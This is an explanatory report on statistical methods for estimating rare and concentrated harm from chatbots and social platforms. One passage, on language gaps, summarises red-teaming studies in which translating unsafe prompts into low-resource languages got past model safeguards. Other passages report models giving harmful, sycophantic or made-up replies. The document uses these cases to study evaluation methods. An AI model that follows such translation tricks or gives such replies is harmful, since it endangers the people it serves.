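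The two measures also produce nearly the same ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is second by mean and third by CVaR, Gemini 1.5 Pro is third by mean and second by CVaR, and the other nine models rank the same on both. The swap could be due to chance, since the two CVaRs differ by 0.28 and a direct comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro had a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. The paper also reports a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, but its table ranks them seventh and eighth on both measures.

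The size of the gaps depends heavily on the scale. On the stretched scale, Llama 3.1 405B's CVaR is five times Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On *H*, the score before stretching, the two would be 0.998 and 0.772, a ratio of 1.3. The researchers say the scores are good for ranking models but don't measure real-world harm.

SHARP is more useful for showing how each model's harm is distributed. The worst 5% of prompts produce about half of the best model's total harm score but only a fifth of the worst model's. Some of this difference is automatic, because rarer harm nearly always looks more concentrated. But it suggests that an average describes a model's failures less well as the model gets safer, since a larger share of the harm comes from a few prompts.

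Tail estimates are also less certain than averages because they rest on fewer cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval is 2.00 to 2.31 for the mean and 6.89 to 10.17 for the CVaR. Differences between prompts explained 26% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for differences between models, so another set of sensitive prompts could give a different tail. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, although the ranking stayed similar when the researchers left out any one judge.

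### A tail over prompts is not a tail over people

SHARP's worst 5% is a set of 45 prompts that no user sent. In real use, 45 people might each send one, or one person might send all 45, and the CVaR over prompts would be the same either way.

The formula applies equally well to people. Each person's total, *T*, is the sum of the harm scores of all the responses they received over a stated period. The per-person CVaR is the average of *T* among the worst-affected share of people. Grouping responses by target instead of user gives a per-target CVaR.

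The two kinds of CVaR can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose 100 people each receive ten responses, again scored from 0 to 10. Model X gives ten people one terrible response each, scored 10. Model Y gives one person ten responses that each score 4, and 60 other people one response each that scores 1. All other responses score 0.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score per response | 0.1 | 0.1 |
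| CVaR, worst 1% of responses | 10 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of people | 10 | 40 |

A developer worried about single catastrophic answers, such as instructions for a weapon, should prefer model Y. Model X is the better choice for a developer worried about people in Bowen Wan's position, who receive many replies that each seem tolerable but together are dangerous. Adding up scores assumes that ten responses scoring 4 are four times as bad as one scoring 10. A developer who doubts that could apply a different damage curve to each person's responses before averaging.

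The tail also has to be small enough. Deployments A and B each produced 100 harmful responses among 10,000 users, but in A they went to 100 different people and in B they all went to one. If each harmful response counts as one unit of harm, the per-person CVaR is as follows.

| Tail | People in it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
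| Worst 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 100 |

SHARP's 5% tail would miss the difference between concentrated and spread-out harm. When every victim fits in the tail, CVaR is total harm divided by the number of people in the tail, however that harm is split among the victims. Harm from chatbots is rare enough that a developer would probably need to use a tail well below 1%. A tail that small contains very few people, and many of them will be heavy users.

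Like other per-user measures, a per-person CVaR needs a log that links responses to accounts, unless testers assign their prompts to real or simulated people.

### Groups inside an average

Developers can test for harm to groups before release, without a log of anyone's conversations. For example, they can write prompts in a particular language or give a simulated user a particular illness. A disaggregated rate is a harm rate calculated for each group. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of responses, and the worst-group rate is the highest group rate.

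Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses go to speakers of one language, and 10% of those are harmful. For everyone else the rate is 0.1%. The overall harm rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%.

A reader would see a model that is safe 99.8% of the time. Yet the small group receives harmful responses at 100 times everyone else's rate, and accounts for half of the total. Now suppose an update halves the majority's rate to 0.05% and raises the small group's from 10% to 12%. The overall rate falls to about 0.17%, so the developer could truthfully announce a 15% improvement even though the model now harms the worst-served users more often.

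A worst-group rate depends on which groups someone thought to compare. Breaking results down by language won't reveal a problem that affects people with epilepsy in every language. A worst-group rate is also a poor way to find one badly affected person. If the victim in deployment B belonged to a group of 1,000 people, that group's harm rate would be only 0.1%, because the other 999 had no harmful responses.

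### The same advice for different people

A model can serve some groups worse than others even when it gives everyone the same answer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about getting in shape for a big event. A moderate calorie deficit is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

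To measure the difference, they wrote general questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without information about the user and once with a user's profile.

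| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

Each range covers the three models' mean scores. Scores differ much more between users than between models. On health advice, the best model scored 0.2 points higher than the worst for highly vulnerable users, but every model scored over two points lower for these users than for users with low vulnerability. An overall average would hide this gap. If 1% of users were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, GPT-5's average for health advice would be 5.38, compared with 5.40 if all users had low vulnerability.

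Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the gap would close if people mentioned their circumstances when asking for advice. They added to the prompts either details that users said they would disclose or details that professionals considered relevant to safety, but neither closed the gap completely.

The main weakness is that the judge is an AI. It might mark down any advice after reading a profile full of debt and illness, and the researchers didn't check its scores against those of human experts. They warn against relying on the exact numbers and put more trust in the direction of the effect, which was the same for all three models and both subjects. A good further test would use profiles with serious problems unrelated to the question. If scores still fell, the judge would be reacting to misfortune in general rather than to the danger of the advice.

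Harm ratings also vary with the grader's background. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included, so the prompt itself mattered far more. Still, averaging scores across graders can understate harm that mainly one group recognises.

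### Gaps between languages

In early tests, safeguards were much weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated unsafe English prompts into such languages and raised their success rate at getting past one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). On MultiJail, a 2024 benchmark, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

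*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe responses to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The paper calls this difference statistically insignificant, although a simple comparison of the tens of thousands of responses would make it significant. The difference is still far smaller than the threefold gap of 2024.

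But that comparison averages over models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were marginally safer in the low-resource languages, so their gaps were slightly negative. The gap was 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. Lee and colleagues state that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

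Models can give more harmful answers in English than in another language. In their main experiment, which covered threats to national security and public safety, Lee and colleagues tested 14 models on adversarial prompts in English and in Korean translation. On a 100-point harm scale, the Korean answers scored about ten points lower on average. They were also about half as long, which leaves less room for harmful detail, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers classified answers only as harmful or not.

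Government AI safety institutes jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with human annotators checking the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind English, with every language within about 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, however, English was 8% behind the best other language for one model and 14% behind for the other. The institutes relied on a single run and few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

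A developer therefore has to measure which language is worst served rather than assume it, and also has to measure how accurate the grader is in each language. Vij and colleagues also had an AI judge grade the answers, and it disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The judge often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Errors on that scale could easily create or hide a ten-point gap between languages.

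A low harm rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101 looked 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28 out of 1. A worst-group harm rate would have ranked its Yoruba speakers among the best served, even though they were getting a worse product. Developers should publish a measure of comprehension or usefulness beside each group's harm rate.

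The safety gap between languages can widen without any language becoming less safe, if some improve faster than others. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested the Qwen family of models, which accept both text and images. It found that, for prompts where the danger lay mainly in the text, the gap between high-resource languages and the rest rose from 2.5 in Qwen2 to 7.0 in Qwen2.5 and 11.9 in Qwen3. Safety training probably helped most in the languages with the most training data.

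Published rates often can't show any of this. Anthropic's single-turn rate for Fable 5.1 combines results from prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, an overall harm rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in every language, or 3% in six of them and about 19% in the seventh. Nothing suggests the results were that uneven, but a separate rate for each language would show whether they were. None of these studies tested the claim by Bowen Wan's parents that ChatGPT's safeguards were weaker in Chinese.

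### When the group is too small

Dividing results into groups leaves fewer responses in each, so the estimates are less certain. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. It found no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages together. That is good evidence of a gap for this model, but differences between individual languages are much harder to establish.

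| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9–14.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5–19.7% |

The intervals here were calculated from the counts using the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples. Tagalog and Swahili differ by three responses, so the test can't establish which has the weaker safeguards. It also can't show that English is perfectly safe, because if the true rate of unsafe responses were 4%, about one in 20 samples of 75 responses would contain none. Measuring rates far below 4% requires methods other than counting failures in a test.

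Picking out the worst group makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests 50 groups with 100 prompts each, and the true harm rate is 2% in all of them. There is a 54% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 6% or more. The developer would then report a worst-group rate at least three times the true one, and might spend months trying to fix a difference between groups that doesn't exist. With more groups, or fewer prompts in each, the highest measured rate would tend to be even further above the true one.

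The simplest remedy is to test the apparent worst group again with new prompts. If its true rate is 2%, a second test of 100 prompts has less than a 2% chance of reaching 6% again. Testers can also write as many prompts for a small group as for a large one, so they can measure the rate for a language spoken by 1% of users as precisely as the rate for English. This isn't possible with logs, because a group with few users will always have few responses. A developer working from logs can combine several months of data, or use a statistical model that pulls each small group's rate towards the average of similar groups. This adjustment makes false alarms less likely, but it can also hide real harm to a small group.

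## Estimating harms too rare to appear in a test

A test can find no harmful responses even when the true harm rate is above zero. On a service that gives a billion responses a day, a rate too low for the test to catch can still mean thousands of harmful responses daily.

### The rule of three

If a model's true harm rate is *p* and its responses are independent, the chance that *n* responses are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* responses without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below

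3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. The paper recommended the rule for *n* above 30.

The table applies the rule to a service with a billion responses a day, assuming the test prompts are a random sample of real use.

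| Responses tested, none harmful | 95% upper bound on harm rate | Harmful responses a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The last column is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on none of them could still fail on up to 0.57% of similar prompts. If one in 1,000 real requests were like these prompts, a billion requests would include a million of them, and the model could respond harmfully to up to 5,700.

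A test with no failures is good evidence that a model is safe only if an unsafe model would probably have failed it. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1% it would do so 59% of the time, and at 0.01%, 95%.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every harmful response. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that before interpreting a count of zero, reviewers ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If a grader catches only half of the harmful responses, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

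Even very large samples can miss rare harms. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a team at OpenAI audited about 700,000 real ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4, and found none. They calculated that the audit could rule out any new kind that made up more than about 0.003% of responses, or roughly 29,000 a day at a billion responses a day. This bound is about seven times higher than the rule of three alone would give, because they assumed that the audit might miss a problem with fewer than ten examples and allowed for up to ten different new problems.

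### Many responses from the same people

Responses to the same person are often alike, so each additional one carries less information than a response to someone new. Let *m* be the number of responses per person and ρ the correlation between two responses to the same person. The design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. This is the same factor that measured overdispersion in the beta-binomial model.

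Suppose a developer grades 10,000 responses, 100 from each of 100 users. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the sample is only as informative as about 917 independent responses.

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, each user's responses are either all harmful or all harmless, so reading more than one per user adds no information. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* notes that most correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.20. A developer would have to estimate the correlation for chatbot harm from its own logs.

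If none of the 10,000 responses is harmful, using 917 instead of 10,000 in the rule of three raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.03% to 0.33%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A beta-binomial model with the same numbers gives a bound of about 0.13%. At a billion responses a day, that means up to 1.3 million harmful responses, compared with up to 300,000 under the 0.03% bound.

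Heavy users reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose ten of the 100 users supplied 820 responses each and the other 90 supplied 20 each. The right value for *m* is then the size-biased mean of responses per user, which is 676 instead of 100, and the effective sample size drops to about 146.

Responses to the same test prompt can also be similar. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so if one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful.

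### Importance sampling

A model's replies vary at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

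Answering every request 10,000 times is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a version of the model that is more prone to harm, then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, while keeping it close enough to the original for the correction to work. For each response *x*ᵢ, they calculated *p*(*x*ᵢ), the probability that the original model would write it, and *q*(*x*ᵢ), the probability that the altered model would. With *h*(*x*ᵢ) equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated risk from *k* responses is

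(1 ÷ *k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it half the time. Out of 1,000 responses from the altered model, about 500 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. Adding the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct risk. The same number of responses from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

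For the harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses but used a tenth as many responses. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in two of the models, on small sets of leading but harmless questions.

Angell and colleagues then had another AI model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. Two people who want the same thing can therefore face very different risks, and someone who keeps using the riskier wording could receive harmful replies repeatedly.

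The altered model has to be able to produce every kind of harm that the original can, or the estimate will be too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, for example, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then loosened the definition of "toxic" and reused the same responses. At the loosest definition, the importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low.

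Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through each response, copies the partial responses that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate correct. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses per estimate, its average estimates were off by 14% to 26% in three categories of harm, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling. On one of the story prompts, though, the reference figure was based on only 13 toxic stories out of about a million, so importance sampling's 35% error there could be due to chance.

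Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' internal parameters, so outside researchers can't use the method on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, although its developer could. They also tested only single-turn conversations and relied on an AI grader.

### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method designed for models that researchers can only prompt. It reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones.

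RARETRAP first sends the model 1,000 random prompts and scores the severity of each response. The score that the worst 10% reach becomes the first threshold. RARETRAP then varies the 100 prompts behind those responses and keeps only variations that still reach the threshold, which gives a new set of 1,000. The worst 10% of that set determine a higher threshold, and the process repeats until enough responses reach the target severity. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are the events of passing each threshold, and *F*ₘ is the target, then

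P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₘ given *F*ₘ₋₁).

In one run, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of unguided random prompts would have produced only about one such response.

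Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong and highly repetitive responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for overlong ones only. With prompts from the same source, the open-weight models' chance of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% to 100%. These failures waste computing power, and their rates don't measure harm to people.

RARETRAP's main weakness is its prompts. It creates them by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a second model's vocabulary, so they don't represent what people type. Changing the second model also changes the result. Qwen3.8-27B's chance of a highly repetitive response was 5.0% with one source of prompts and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues state that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they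 didn't check its accuracy for much rarer events.

Adapting RARETRAP to abusive or dangerous responses would require a grader that scores severity in fine steps. A grader that only passes or fails each response provides no intermediate thresholds for RARETRAP to follow towards the rare event.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of one event from forecasting when rare failures might emerge at scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic, presents a method for using tests of only 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among, say, 100,000.

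For each test prompt, they measured the probability *p* that the model would respond with the harmful behaviour, even if that probability was tiny. They converted it to a score,

−log(−log *p*),

and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts it would take to find one that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the forecast.

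Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about one in 460 for the riskiest in 10,000, and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. This would warn even a tester who saw no harm in the first 1,000 prompts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. For forecasts of the riskiest prompt across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were within that range, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than grading whole responses. A smaller experiment that checked sampled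 responses for a telling keyword was typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

The largest deployments in the study had 500,000 prompts. Extending the line to a billion would mean extrapolating much further than the study did. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, which won't hold if attackers change their approach after a release.

### Why these methods don't show who is harmed

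All of these methods have prompts or responses as their unit, even when the prompts come from real users.

| Method | What it estimates | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Chance of a harmful reply to one prompt | A fixed set chosen by researchers |
| RARETRAP | Share of prompts that draw a severe response | Random strings built from a second model |
| Forecasting | Risk of the worst prompt in a larger set | Same distribution in testing and real use |
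| OpenAI's deployment simulation | Share of responses that are harmful | Recent real conversations |

In OpenAI's simulation, Williams and colleagues took real conversations from an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They predicted 36.5 harassing responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate after release was 63.4. Because they had removed account identifiers and drawn messages uniformly, these figures can't show whether a few users received most of the harassing responses. The figures also don't identify the people the responses were about.

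Even a perfect estimate would leave this gap, because it would still be a rate. Importance sampling could help if each prompt were linked to the person who sent it. Let *Q*(*c*) be the estimated chance of a harmful reply to prompt *c*. The expected number of harmful responses a person receives is the sum of *Q*(*c*) over every prompt they send. Someone who sends 1,000 prompts, each with a risk of one in 10,000, should expect 0.1 harmful responses, or ten if their wording raises the risk to one in 100.

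### Drawing people before responses

To find repeated harm, a developer can draw a random sample of people and grade every response each person received over a set period. Survey statisticians call this one-stage cluster sampling. In *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, the clusters are groups such as farms. Here, each person's responses form a cluster.

Suppose a service has a million users who each receive 100 responses in a month, and 1,000 of them receive 20 harmful responses each. The harm rate is 0.02%. A developer can grade 10,000 responses. If it draws them at random from all traffic, it should find about two harmful ones, almost certainly from different people, and they will look like isolated mistakes. If it draws 100 people and grades everything they received, it has a 90% chance of finding no victims, but if it finds one, it will see all 20 of that person's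 harmful responses together.

Person-first sampling therefore needs many more responses. The rule of three still applies, but *n* is now the number of people. To be 95% confident that fewer than one user in 1,000 is a victim, a developer would have to check 3,000 people and find no victims, which means grading 300,000 responses. An AI grader could screen them all, and human reviewers could check the responses it flags and a sample of those it passes.

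A developer also has to draw the sample before stripping out account identifiers. Replacing each identifier with a random code would keep one person's responses together without showing reviewers a name, although the text might still identify someone.

### Oversampling and reweighting

A developer can find more victims for the same effort by oversampling the people most likely to be affected. It then has to weight each person by the number of people they stand for, or the results will exaggerate the problem. If π is a person's chance of being in the sample, the estimated number of victims is the sum of

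1 ÷ π

over the victims found.

Suppose that 10,000 of the million users are heavy users, and that 900 of the 1,000 victims are among them. A simple random sample of 2,000 users would include about two victims. A sample of 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 others should include about 90. Each heavy user in the sample represents ten heavy users, so the 90 victims represent 900. Without this weighting, the developer would report that 4.5% of users were victims, when the true figure is 0.1%.

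This design gives little information about the other 990,000 users. The 1,000 people sampled from this group will probably include none of its 100 victims, and by the rule of three, finding none is consistent with almost 3,000 victims in the group. Finding a single victim would add 990 to the estimate. Oversampling heavy users helps only to the extent that they suffer more of the harm. A developer could also oversample people whose earlier conversations showed signs of distress and apply the same correction.

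The same approach works for targets. A developer would count how many responses named each person, whether harmful or not, then oversample the people named most often and grade every output about them. Celebrities would dominate that group, so the developer should create a second group for people whose mentions had suddenly risen. The second group would probably have included Will Stancil on the day Grok users targeted him.

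Rarely named people, such as Chloe in the earlier example, would mostly be in neither group. A developer could draw names at random from the people outside both groups and ask the model several differently worded questions about each. This would catch a falsehood that the model repeats, but not a user who harasses someone in private conversations.

There is also a cheaper design that starts from the harm. A developer takes a random sample of harmful responses, from whatever screening it already does, and counts *x*, the total number of harmful responses that each recipient received. The plain average of *x* is the size-biased mean. To undo the bias and get the average per victim, the developer weights each draw by 1/*x*, which works out as

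concentration = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*x*).

In deployment C, where one person received 50 harmful responses and 50 others received one each, half of the draws have an *x* of 50 and half have an *x* of 1. The average of 1/*x* is 0.51, so the concentration is 1.96, the same as the direct count. A few hundred draws would reveal harm as concentrated as this, and the developer would open only those recipients' records. Counting by target instead of recipient works the same way. However, a screen that misses mild responses will also miss the people who receive many of them, so this design can't replace a random sample of people.

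## Counting victims instead of posts: platform and crime surveys

Researchers can find repeated harm without a log by asking people in a survey what happened to them. Online platforms have run such surveys while publishing figures based on views, and the two kinds of figure can differ by a factor of hundreds. Criminologists have used surveys for much longer and have argued for years about how to count the people who suffer most.

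### View prevalence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes what it calls the prevalence of many kinds of banned content, which is the share of all views that go to that content. It estimates this share by having reviewers label a sample. This is view prevalence, which differs from victim prevalence, the share of people harmed at least once.

Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) reported that bullying and harassment that broke its rules made up 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram (five or six in every 10,000) and 0.14–0.15% on Facebook in the third quarter of 2021. Facebook's figure was 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, up from 0.06–0.07% the quarter before, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

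Bullying prevalence rose again later in 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed this largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the sample. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as steady in most areas, with two exceptions, neither of them bullying. Comparisons with earlier years need care because Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

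The bullying figure also covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It leaves out, for example, a joke that only the victim's classmates would recognise as cruel.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which it estimates by sampling views and having reviewers decide whether each video broke the rules. The published 95% confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a rate of 0.08–0.09% for the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017.

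This single rate covers all of YouTube's rules except those on spam, so it doesn't show how much harassment there is. It measures views of videos, so a hundred abusive comments under a harmless video wouldn't change it. The rate also changes when YouTube changes its rules. YouTube noted that stricter rules on gambling content raised it slightly in 2025.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

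From 27 June to 8 July 2021, Instagram's researchers asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Meta (2024) described the method and results in an internal presentation that later became a court exhibit. Almost 240,000 people took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group CCDH.

Each person answered questions about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" The possible answers were yes, in the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; and no. If someone reported any recent problems, Instagram picked one at random and asked how often it had happened, where on the app, and whether they knew the person responsible.

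| Experience in the last seven days | Share of users asked |
|---|---|
| Saw discrimination against others | 25.3% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% |
| Saw self-harm or threats of it | 6.7% |

Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, according to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee. Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021.

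The most quoted result is that 51.6% of respondents had at least one of the problems they were asked about within a week. CCDH calls all 22 issues online harms, but they included too many adverts, a frozen app and a lost password, so the figure doesn't measure serious harm. It also understates the share of respondents with at least one of the 22 issues, because nobody answered about more than five.

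Users who received unwanted advances reported an average of three or four during the week. Instagram's researchers multiplied this average by the share of users affected, which is the same as multiplying victim prevalence by concentration. The result was roughly 40 unwanted advances per 100 users per week.

That average understates the worst cases because the researchers counted the highest answer option, "10+", as exactly ten. Someone who received 80 unwanted advances in a week added no more to the average than someone who received ten.

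### Why the two figures are so far apart

View prevalence for bullying on Instagram was 0.05–0.06% in the summer of the survey, and 31.1% of surveyed users aged 22 to 26 said they had seen someone bully another person in the past week. The second figure is more than 500 times the first, but the two are compatible because they measure shares of different things, views and users.

Most of that gap could come from counting people over a week instead of single views. Suppose each view has an independent 0.055% chance of showing bullying. A person who views about 680 posts in a week, or 97 a day, then has a 31% chance of seeing at least one case. Among users aged 45 and over, 10.6% had seen bullying, which would take about 200 views a week. These are ordinary amounts of scrolling, so Meta's per-view rate could be accurate even if nearly a third of young adults saw bullying in a week.

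View prevalence measures how often people see bullying, but it can't measure how often people are the targets, because it weights each post by its audience. Suppose a teenager receives 50 abusive messages that nobody else sees, while 50,000 people see a mildly insulting post about someone else. Removing the post would cut views of bullying by 99.9% but wouldn't help the teenager.

Much of the worst contact happens in private, so a figure based on post views largely misses it. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages or chat. For bullying, CCDH puts the share at 60.1%. People could name more than one part of the app, so some of them had also had these problems in comments or elsewhere.

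The third difference is that surveys count experiences people didn't want, including those a platform leaves out because they don't break its rules. Bejar testified that at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported didn't technically violate company policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked benign to outside observers. These findings came from Facebook's reporting tools before 2015, so they can't be combined with the Instagram results to calculate how many bad experiences fell outside the rules in 2021.

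Harmful content can look benign because the harm depends on who sent it and what came before. "Nice photo" is harmless from a friend but frightening from a man whose last three accounts the recipient has blocked. A grader who reads one chatbot reply without the earlier conversation can miss harm for the same reason.

A platform shouldn't necessarily delete content that looks harmless, even if it upsets someone. Bejar said that 90% of people whose posts were reported hadn't meant to upset anyone. He proposed giving teenagers a simple way to mark contact as unwanted and explain why, rather than widening bans. View prevalence can be a good measure of how well Meta enforces its rules even if it is a poor measure of what happens to teenagers.

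Some harms have no view prevalence figure because nobody can write a full rule against them. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it can't provide a figure for misinformation because there is no way to list everything that would be prohibited.

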